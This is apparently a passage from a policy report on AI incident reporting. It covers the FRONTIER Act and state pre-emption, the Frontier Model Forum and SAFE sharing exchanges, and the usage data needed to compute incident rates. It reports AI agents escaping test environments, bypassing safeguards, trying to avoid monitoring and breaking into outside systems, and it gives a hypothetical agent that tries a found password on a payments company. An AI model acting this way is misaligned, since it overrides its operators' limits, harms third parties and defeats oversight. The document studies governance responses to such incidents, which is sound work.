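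Employees could use the FRONTIER Act's public channel in confidence, but the bill would not protect them from dismissal. The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act is intended to provide that protection.

### The case for one national receiver

Most of the dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Her office has said that it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

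A single receiver could compare every frontier developer's reports under one definition. It could see, for example, that three companies' agents had escaped from similar test environments, even if the companies were based in different states. Combining reports after the fact is hard, as American cybersecurity shows with its many overlapping reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act would also replace state duties that mostly depend on injury with a broader duty, and states that opted in would still see the reports.

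Obernolte argues that developers need "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns that states may define AI products differently and that compliance would burden small businesses most. This argument applies better to AI law in general than to incident reporting, because the state reporting duties fall on a few very large developers and the three states use essentially the same definition.

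The trade group's best-known figure is its economist's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and that most of the money is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate, too, is almost no help in judging the cost of reporting an incident to California as well as the federal government.

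### The fear of losing the state duties

Opponents worry that Congress would cancel the only American laws that require frontier developers to report these incidents before anyone knew whether the federal replacement worked. The text of the FRONTIER Act gives this worry some support, because it sets no delayed start for pre-emption, so states could lose their powers on the day the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to create the reporting channel that developers must use. For up to six months, a developer might have nowhere to file an ordinary report, and California could not demand one.

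The pre-emption clause is also wider than the duty that would replace the state laws. The federal duty covers only four kinds of incident with frontier models, while the clause covers a developer's reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) nevertheless describes pre-emption as matching the functions the Act takes over. A court might limit the clause to frontier models because of its heading. Otherwise, a state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report a serious failure, even though federal law would not require a report either.

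In the chatbot case, a state could probably require the firm behind the health app to report the man's injury, because the bill lets states regulate companies that only deploy AI. It probably could not require the same report from the developer, the company that could correct the model for every app. If the firm had trained its own version of the model, it might also count as a developer and be exempt from the state's rule.

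State legislators also want to keep the power to try new approaches. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Section 9 would bar the core of that bill. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but at a debate on 1 December he objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". An earlier draft of the federal package had a three-year limit, but Section 9 has no end date.

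Congress could set up a single national receiver for incident reports without barring states from acting. Other states could copy SB 53's provision for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. A developer would then file once, and the state duty would apply again if the federal one failed. This seems a better way to avoid duplicate reports than abolishing the state duties in advance.

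On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. For incident reporting, it may not be obvious which law is more protective. If California shortened its deadline to 48 hours but still required an injury in most cases, its rule would be faster than the federal one but would cover fewer incidents. A workable floor would require comparing the deadline and the definition separately.

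### The draft from Anthropic

The argument became angrier in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and would override state and local reporting rules and state rules on public disclosure and outside audits.

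Much of the criticism concerned the draft's limits on the government's power to stop a dangerous model, but the draft would also affect reporting. Wiblin argued that it would undo most of the California, Illinois and New York laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Critics could also cite Anthropic's June statement, quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

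Bullock was more favourable. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and suggesting that distrust of the executive branch could justify weaker federal powers. But Bullock also said the draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules. That could be a serious weakness for incident reporting, because nobody can list in advance every fact that a report on a new kind of failure will need.

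Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. In the statement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft left whistleblower laws and state liability law in place. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He promised no changes on incident reporting, which he gave as an example of an area where common federal standards make sense, so Anthropic presumably still wants a single federal reporting duty.

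### Prospects in the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill in December. The November elections changed the negotiations by giving Democrats majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting, but she had not released its full text by late November.

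A stronger bill could still fail after passing the House, because President Trump can veto it. In March, his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

H.R. 9477 has an active sponsor in Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety in November. The caucus's members plan to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Moran's bill would leave state reporting duties in place, which avoids the dispute over pre-emption but means companies would have to file a federal report as well as the state ones. H.R. 9333 would also leave state laws in place and would require the least of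 companies, which probably makes it the easiest to pass under a divided government.

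## Exchanges run by companies: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

AI companies can voluntarily tell one another what has gone wrong. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, have exchanged some safety information since 2025. In August 2026, a much larger group of technology companies proposed an exchange called SAFE for incidents that involve AI agents. Both groups face the obstacle McGregor described in June 2026, that a company's honest account of a harm can help somebody sue it.

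### Why companies avoid writing things down

McGregor sees this risk growing. Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. It used to have little effect on software, but American courts have begun to treat social media platforms as products and may do the same with AI systems. He cites the March verdict against Meta and Google, a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Plaintiffs in such cases can demand the same frank account of what went wrong that engineers need to prevent the next failure, so the better a company understands its failures, the more reason it has not to write them down.

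But companies already record a lot in the complaints and bug reports that he calls "incident analogues". Leaving out the word "harm" probably gives them little protection, since a court can order a company to hand over its complaints too. Suppose three customers had already told the health app's owner that the chatbot gave bad advice about blood thinners. A lawyer for the man with the bleeding stomach would want those messages because they show that the firm knew. A firm that keeps no incident register still has the messages, but nobody has connected them with each other or with last month's update to the model. So the fear of lawsuits may deprive the public of explanations more than of raw records.

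McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. For example, the lawyers might tell the app's engineers that the chatbot must ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller, without telling them about the man in hospital. McGregor is working on such a design with an organisation called Arcadia Impact. He also tells company lawyers that incident records are the best way to prove that a product is getting safer. His approach could work well inside one company, but it would help outsiders less, because the lawyers would remove the facts that another company needs to recognise the same failure in its own product.

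### What the companies were already counting

News emerged in September 2026 that the largest developers had far more records of misbehaving models than they had published. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring.

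The figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. For example, a hypothetical 4% rate over 500,000 runs would give 20,000 incidents. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions only a little over 80 losses of control, but the two figures probably differ mostly because they measure different things.

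These investigations show that companies will document failures in some circumstances, and Anthropic even publishes rates. Mills notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where it could not complete the task any other way. This fits McGregor's account reasonably well, since nobody can sue over a test that injured no one. It also supports his advice to begin with security, where companies are used to keeping records.

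Liability was not the only reason incidents stayed hidden. OpenAI's agents breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the company did not identify the breach until August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine. The evidence had been in OpenAI's logs all along, but the company had not looked at it, so a legal promise not to use incident reports in court would not have led to an earlier search.

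OpenAI has since set up its own disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then sort it by how much investigation it needs. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI promises to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, especially those that involve other organisations, which are the cases in which somebody outside OpenAI most needs to know. When Singapore's government asked AI companies in October to share incidents immediately, OpenAI agreed to alert affected organisations once it was confident that something had happened, but it would not commit to a deadline. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want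 to hear at once. He supported common standards, with each government setting its own deadline.

A process like this can inform the public about only one company, under definitions that the company chooses. To find out whether three developers' agents escape in the same way, someone has to compare their records.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

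- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats from people who try to gain access to the models or manipulate them, including the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A company that hears of a weakness in a rival's model may check its own model for the same weakness, but presumably may not tell the rival's customers about it. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

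A small group suits this kind of exchange. If one member finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a toxin, the other five can try the same prompt on their models and fix any weaknesses they find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* indicates that members can share the material itself as well as a description of it, so recipients don't have to reconstruct the attack. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples or totals that would let outsiders check this.

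The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It keeps this exchange separate because companies share information with each other continuously and expect something useful in return, while a mandatory report goes only one way. If telling Google about a weakness could also create a duty to tell a regulator, OpenAI would have a reason to tell Google less.

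That reasoning matches Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from accountability. But the Forum also wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly, with help from the companies that must report, and it considers voluntary channels better suited to most near misses. Broad legal duties, it argues, would overwhelm officials with reports and could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This position suits the Forum's members, who are the main targets of the reporting laws. NASA's aviation system also relies on voluntary reports of near misses, but any pilot can read them. Regulators, researchers and companies outside the Forum would not see near misses reported only to its exchange.

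In the summer of 2026, models from several members of the exchange broke out of test environments at around the same time. A confidential warning from the first company to notice could have helped the others, but it is not public whether any member sent one. A reader commenting on *Safe for Whom?*, an August CircleID article about SAFE, claimed that Anthropic was not examining its own logs until OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, a public announcement prompted Anthropic to check, not a warning through the exchange. Hugging Face is not a member, so the exchange would not have warned it in any case.

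### What SAFE would require

On 27 July 2026 about two dozen companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open tools for AI security. It had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That day the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the alliance's proposal for an alternative, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and invited comments. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

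SAFE concentrates on what AI systems do to other people's computers. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report an incident if an AI system:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission

They would also report certain near misses. The duty to report would apply whatever the company's intentions. If an agent treated a real website as part of an exercise and attacked it, the company could offer that as an explanation but would still have to report the attack. This is the explanation that best fits the break-ins of 2026, many of which began as tests.

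Members would have to preserve detailed evidence, including the prompts, a record of the agent's actions, its permissions and the passwords or keys it used. SAFE would keep the reports confidential, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that anyone could use. Reviews would cover the model as well as monitoring, tools, suppliers and the people in charge. That matters for agents because a model that behaves badly in one company's software may be harmless in another's if it has fewer permissions there.

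The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, with governance that represents the whole field and no single company controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

The companies whose agents prompted the proposal have not joined the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google and Meta were not members either. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum. Mistral, a French developer, has also joined the alliance, and Nvidia trains its own models. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, but he did not say that OpenAI was one of them.

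The alliance's politics may be part of the explanation. Weatherford said that Nvidia wanted to "get in front of this conversation" about regulating AI, including open models. In its case for SAFE, Red Hat blames proprietary models for the Hugging Face break-in and credits open ones with helping to resolve it. A company that sells proprietary models could reasonably worry about how such a group would describe its failures. But OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter supporting open-source AI that led to the alliance, so they cannot object to everything it stands for.

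SAFE appears to have made little progress since August. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments. The alliance has kept growing, but a company can join without committing to report anything. When the software company GitLab joined in October, its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), discussed open tools and the risks of agents but did not mention SAFE.

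### A near miss under SAFE

Suppose SAFE is running and a hotel chain has joined. On Thursday 4 March 2027, the chain uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its booking site. The agent follows a link out of the copy and reaches the live system of a payments company. It finds an old password in a file and tries it, but the system rejects it. The chain's security team notices an hour later and stops the agent at once.

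Without SAFE, the team would probably delete the password, restrict the agent and close the ticket. The payments company would see one failed login among thousands. No law described so far would require the chain to tell anyone, because it is not a frontier developer and nobody was hurt.

Under SAFE, the attempt would count as a near miss. If the team had become suspicious and let the agent carry on, it would have been a reportable incident instead. The draft covers only some near misses. If it covers this one, and the usual deadlines apply and run from 4 March, the hotel chain would have reporting deadlines to meet in the spring.

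| Deadline | What the hotel chain does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the payments company about the login attempt |
| 72 hours | Nothing, because this deadline is for warning customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days (10 March) | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days (3 April) | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative limits allow |
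| 90 days (2 June) | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

The payments company would benefit first, because it could check whether the old password worked anywhere else. The wider benefit depends on SAFE's analysts. If two other members had reported agents that followed links out of test copies, the analysts could recommend that test environments block every outside address by default, and publish a simple check for it. Jacob Krell, who works for the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses like this would be SAFE's most valuable reports, because failed attempts otherwise never become public. He adds that the existing system for software vulnerabilities does not suit them. When an agent uses access it should not have, it has not revealed a bug that can be numbered and patched, and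 it may not do the same thing next time.

The company that trained the model might still not learn of the incident. If the agent ran on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer would be outside the exchange, even though it could change the model for every customer and search its own logs for similar behaviour. SAFE could solve this by treating the developer as an affected organisation whether or not it had joined. The draft's focus on security also leaves out near misses unrelated to security, such as the pharmacist's refusal to sell ibuprofen to a man on warfarin.

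### Would members report honestly?

A member that kept quiet about its agent would be breaking a promise rather than a law. Aviation's reporting system is also voluntary, but pilots know that controllers and radar may have detected their mistake anyway, and that filing a report can spare them a penalty. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who commented on the CircleID article, asked what SAFE could offer in place of these incentives. The article's author, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, agreed that this was a good point and said SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. It would do so only if companies used it, and very few companies used the American railways' copy of NASA's aviation system.

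Lawsuits are the more serious deterrent. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that the draft says "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff can request the evidence that a company preserves for SAFE. This is a stronger form of McGregor's problem. A company that only keeps complaints can avoid explaining them, but a SAFE member would have to preserve the full record and write an account of it within four business days. A company that follows its lawyers' advice might report mainly the incidents that the victim already knows about, or those in which most of the blame falls on a supplier. SAFE would then draw skewed lessons, and nobody outside the companies could tell how skewed they were.

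The drafters think this fear is exaggerated. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. The alliance is relying on a habit from cybersecurity, where companies have long shared intelligence about attacks. That habit may not carry over, because such intelligence usually describes an attack on the company, whereas a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to someone else, who may have a claim for damages.

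Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can log everything the model does, to a flight recorder. American aviation keeps flight recorders separate from NASA's system and sends them to accident investigators. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence those investigators receive and offer confidentiality like NASA's, but without the legislation that supports both aviation systems. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) adds that removing names was still only a design principle in the draft.

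Companies cannot fix this by agreement, because a contract between members does not bind a court or an injured outsider. The same limit presumably applies to the Forum's agreement, though its members mostly exchange information about flaws and threats, which is less dangerous to them than an account of an injury. Legislators would have to provide legal protection. H.R. 9477, a bill before Congress, would provide it for reports to the Commerce Department, but reports to a private exchange would need their own clause. Flores observed that voters may not want to give AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents escaped.

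### Rivals as judges

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other and what they may agree to do together. A description of how an agent escaped is unlikely to cause legal trouble. A report that reveals when a new model will be ready is riskier, and so is a joint recommendation to stop using a particular supplier's software. Uncertainty about the law can itself make companies cautious. Lawfare suggests that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they may have kept to models already on the market because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so the most useful warnings may concern the systems that companies are most reluctant to discuss. The Forum's narrow scope and list of permitted uses are one way to address this problem. SAFE has far more members and plans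 to recommend security controls, so it would probably need more legal advice than the Forum, but its draft so far promises only to respect existing law.

Members would also judge other members. SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance would analyse the reports it receives, whereas NASA has no stake in which airline looks bad. Several members sell security products, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announces the exchange alongside a long list of members' tools. An analyst who works for a security company might honestly conclude that an incident calls for the kind of product their employer sells. The drafters propose independent governance that no vendor controls, which would help a great deal if they achieve it. They have not yet said who would hold the reports or choose the analysts.

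CircleID's Accascina is most concerned about publication. He accepts that individual reports should stay confidential, but wants the lessons to be public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. Under his proposal, the company whose system failed could correct errors and point out real dangers, but not decide alone what was safe to publish. He also thinks SAFE should bring in public institutions now, while the categories are still open to change. As a warning, he cites the internet's system of names and addresses, which industry began to run in the late 1990s but whose international legitimacy was not settled until 2016.

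His proposal would not give governments a veto or access to confidential reports. Bodies such as the OECD would help design SAFE's categories and data format, and spread its lessons to countries with no companies in the alliance. In return, they would ask for its combined findings. This would be a modest form of federation. The drafters could start from the OECD's existing criteria. Shared criteria are needed for practical as well as political reasons. If SAFE invents its own fields, its report on the hotel chain's agent will be as hard to match with other records as the hospital's record of the man with the bleeding stomach.

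## Requiring companies to share usage data

Without usage data, incident reports cannot show how common a failure is, and AI companies hold most of that data. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should collect it and connect it with reports of harm.

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information. Integration data covers which applications and industries use a model, application usage data covers what people do with an application, and incident and impact data covers what goes wrong and how AI affects society. If a regulator learned that a recruitment tool rejects applicants because of their names, it could use the other two kinds of data to find out how many employers screen CVs with that tool, and whether competing tools run on the same model and may discriminate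 in the same way. They cite medicine as one precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration connects individual doctors' observations with data on a drug's effects across the population, and it can respond with a new warning label or by taking the drug off the market.

### Who holds the data

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and owns the app, so it can see data from every stage. When different companies handle these stages, the data is split between them.

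| Arrangement | Example | Who can see how people use it |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains the model, runs it and owns the app | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| A developer runs its model for another company's app | Duolingo Max, a language-learning service that uses GPT-4 | Duolingo, and OpenAI to a limited extent |
| A separate host runs the model | Mistral Large on Microsoft's cloud | The app's owner, and Microsoft to a limited extent |
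| An app's owner runs a downloaded model on rented servers | A small firm's health app | The app's owner |
| Someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer | A hobbyist | That person |

The limits on hosts come mostly from their customers, who expect privacy. A host may still process usage data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons, and it can learn a lot without reading any messages. *State of AI* (2026) analyses billions of requests that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects apps to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Each record includes the time, the model, the provider, the amount of text and some geographic information, but not the text itself. A government could use such records to track each model's growth by region, but not to find out how many people had asked about warfarin.

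When somebody else runs an openly downloadable model, the developer receives no usage data, so a duty on developers to share data cannot cover that use. If a large cloud company hosts the model, that company has records. But anyone with suitable hardware can host it, and Stein and colleagues expect it to be difficult to collect data at scale from many small hosts. The missing data would also make a downloadable model's incident rate look too high, because newspapers can report the harm it causes while most of its harmless conversations go uncounted. Surveys can help a little. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, which gives some idea of how many firms do, but not of how many conversations they have with it.

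### What governments would ask for

Stein and colleagues list nine kinds of data that governments could start requesting.

| Data | Usual source | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | Host | Measuring growth and choosing which systems to study | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Volume by sector | Host | Finding critical sectors that depend on a few models | May show competitors where to sell |
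| Volume by region | Host | Comparing AI use with local economic results | May show competitors where to sell |
| Time each month when a model is unavailable | Host | Reducing harm from outages | Competition already discourages outages |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | App's owner | Deciding what to regulate first | May show competitors where to sell |
| Use of tools such as a web browser | App's owner | Judging how far systems can act on their own | May reveal proprietary information |
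| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | App's owner | Studying over-reliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Company records and outside observation | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard, and attackers may learn from the figures |
| Incidents | Reports and outside observation | Preventing repeated failures | Cost, and disputes over what counts |

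The purpose of requests is probably the most valuable item for incident analysis, because it shows how many people were exposed to a particular danger. The list is preliminary and, surprisingly, does not divide volume by model version. In the chatbot case, the developer updated the model a month before the man asked about ibuprofen. A regulator would want to compare reports and conversations from before and after the update, but a yearly total for the model would hide the change.

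Chat logs are the most sensitive item on the list. A government needs them, or something like them, to explain a particular failure, but not to calculate a rate. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep detailed records, such as an agent's activity logs, and give them to investigators on request. That seems better than sending logs to a government in bulk, because an investigator would see only the conversations relevant to an incident.

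### Why incident counts need a denominator

Suppose that in one year people file 40 reports of dangerous medical advice from a popular general chatbot and 10 from a smaller medical one. The general chatbot looks worse if we only count reports, but not if we divide them by the number of conversations.

| | General chatbot | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Conversations | 400 million | 20 million |
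| Reports per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of dangerous answers that lead to a report | 2% | 25% |
| Estimated dangerous answers | 2,000 | 40 |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 5 | 2 |

The medical chatbot has fewer reports but five times the reported rate. Uneven reporting can reverse this result, as the lower half of the table shows. Most of the medical chatbot's users might be nurses, who recognise a dangerous answer and know where to report it, while most of the general chatbot's users would not notice one. If nurses report a quarter of the dangerous answers and the general public reports 2%, the general chatbot gives two and a half times as many dangerous answers per conversation. At these reported rates, the order reverses whenever users are more than five times as likely to report a dangerous answer from the medical chatbot as one from the general chatbot.

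The choice of denominator can have the same effect. If only 1% of the general chatbot's conversations concern medicines, its 40 reports come from four million relevant conversations, or ten per million. If half of the medical chatbot's conversations concern them, its ten reports come from ten million, or one per million. A government that collected only total usage could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a specialised harm.

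Measured rates of harm also depend on the unit used to count usage. In its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, contained a single human prompt. Measuring harm per prompt would make Claude Code look about 13 times as risky for the same article.

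AI use has grown enough to change how people should read incident trends. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 451 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. If reports of harm from ChatGPT had tripled in that time, the number per message would have fallen by almost half.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the rise to the millions of people who had started using GPT models. This explanation is plausible, but readers cannot check whether the services also became less reliable, because the study gives no usage figures and company policy kept the number of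 incidents out of it.

Usage data cannot correct for uneven reporting or for press attention, which affects every public collection. An analyst could estimate the share of harm that people report by checking a random sample of conversations for harm and comparing the result with the reports. But the sample would have to be very large, because at five dangerous answers per million, 250,000 conversations would contain about one.

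### Why companies still need people to report problems

The Microsoft study that Sidhu and colleagues cite is good evidence that reports from people would still be needed even if companies recorded every conversation and monitored it automatically. Between June 2020 and February 2024, people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, but only 13.7% of those in the company's other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also had a higher false alarm rate (11.0% against 3.8%), and AI incidents took longer to fix, partly because engineers often had to pass them from one team to another.

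Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. Such tools detect slow responses and failed requests well, but they are much worse at detecting when a model quickly returns nonsense. These failures, which Chen and colleagues call "invalid inference", accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents they examined closely, and it was often users who noticed them.

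The figures come from a single company, and monitors have probably improved since 2024. But monitors may well miss a larger share of injuries, because a failed request leaves an error in the log and a wrong answer about ibuprofen does not. AI companies screen conversations for harmful content. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that check messages as they pass, slower ones that examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of the logs. But a polite, confident and mistaken reply about painkillers breaks no obvious rule, and the logs don't include the man's hospital admission, which is the clearest sign that something went wrong.

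### What companies already publish

AI companies analyse their usage data and publish some of the results. In October, OpenAI updated its *Signals individual data* (2026), a public dataset on individual ChatGPT accounts. It reports business use separately. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines business accounts using combined figures, and no researcher read customers' messages. Anthropic reports on Claude use several times a year. Its March report covered one week in February 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, a million conversations. By June the company was sampling every day. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) similarly analyses use of Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant.

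| Study | Sample | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations | Business accounts, under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, banned accounts |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts, July 2024 to September 2026 | Business accounts and the programming tool Codex |
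| Anthropic, June 2026 | Continuous sample from Claude's apps and from software that connects directly to Anthropic | Software that reaches Claude through another company's cloud |
| *AI in the Enterprise*, 2026 | 105,000 Copilot conversations from one week in February | Educational institutions, and data under Microsoft's restrictions on moving European customers' data |

The exclusions mostly make sense for a study of work and the economy, but they make the data less useful for studying harm. Deleted conversations and banned accounts probably include a lot of misuse, and the people most worried about chatbots and suicide are often worried about teenagers. A rate that combined reports about users of all ages with topic figures for adults only would be wrong.

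Many of the published figures also cannot serve as denominators, because a regulator cannot tell from a ranking or a ratio how many conversations took place. OpenAI's October map ranks countries by messages per person, and Anthropic reported in June that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. The daily totals that Chatterji and colleagues published are more useful.

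The companies also sort conversations differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares earlier studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All three used the US Labor Department's list of work activities, but Anthropic matched conversations to individual tasks while the other two used broader activities, and each reported results at a different level. Incident databases have the same problem with their taxonomies. A government could largely solve it for usage data by asking every company the same question.

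A deeper objection is that companies choose what to release. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel as saying there is "no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to fill this gap.

In spring 2026, Anthropic tried another approach, letting three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, design their own studies of Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the terms. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from consumer plans and none from business customers. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the researchers were free to publish findings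 that embarrassed the company. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

That finding is useful for setting priorities, and Anthropic might not have looked for it. But the pilot depended on the company's goodwill. Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about what data to share. It also found the process slow and expensive, which suggests it would be hard to repeat with hundreds of researchers.

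### Studying conversations without reading them

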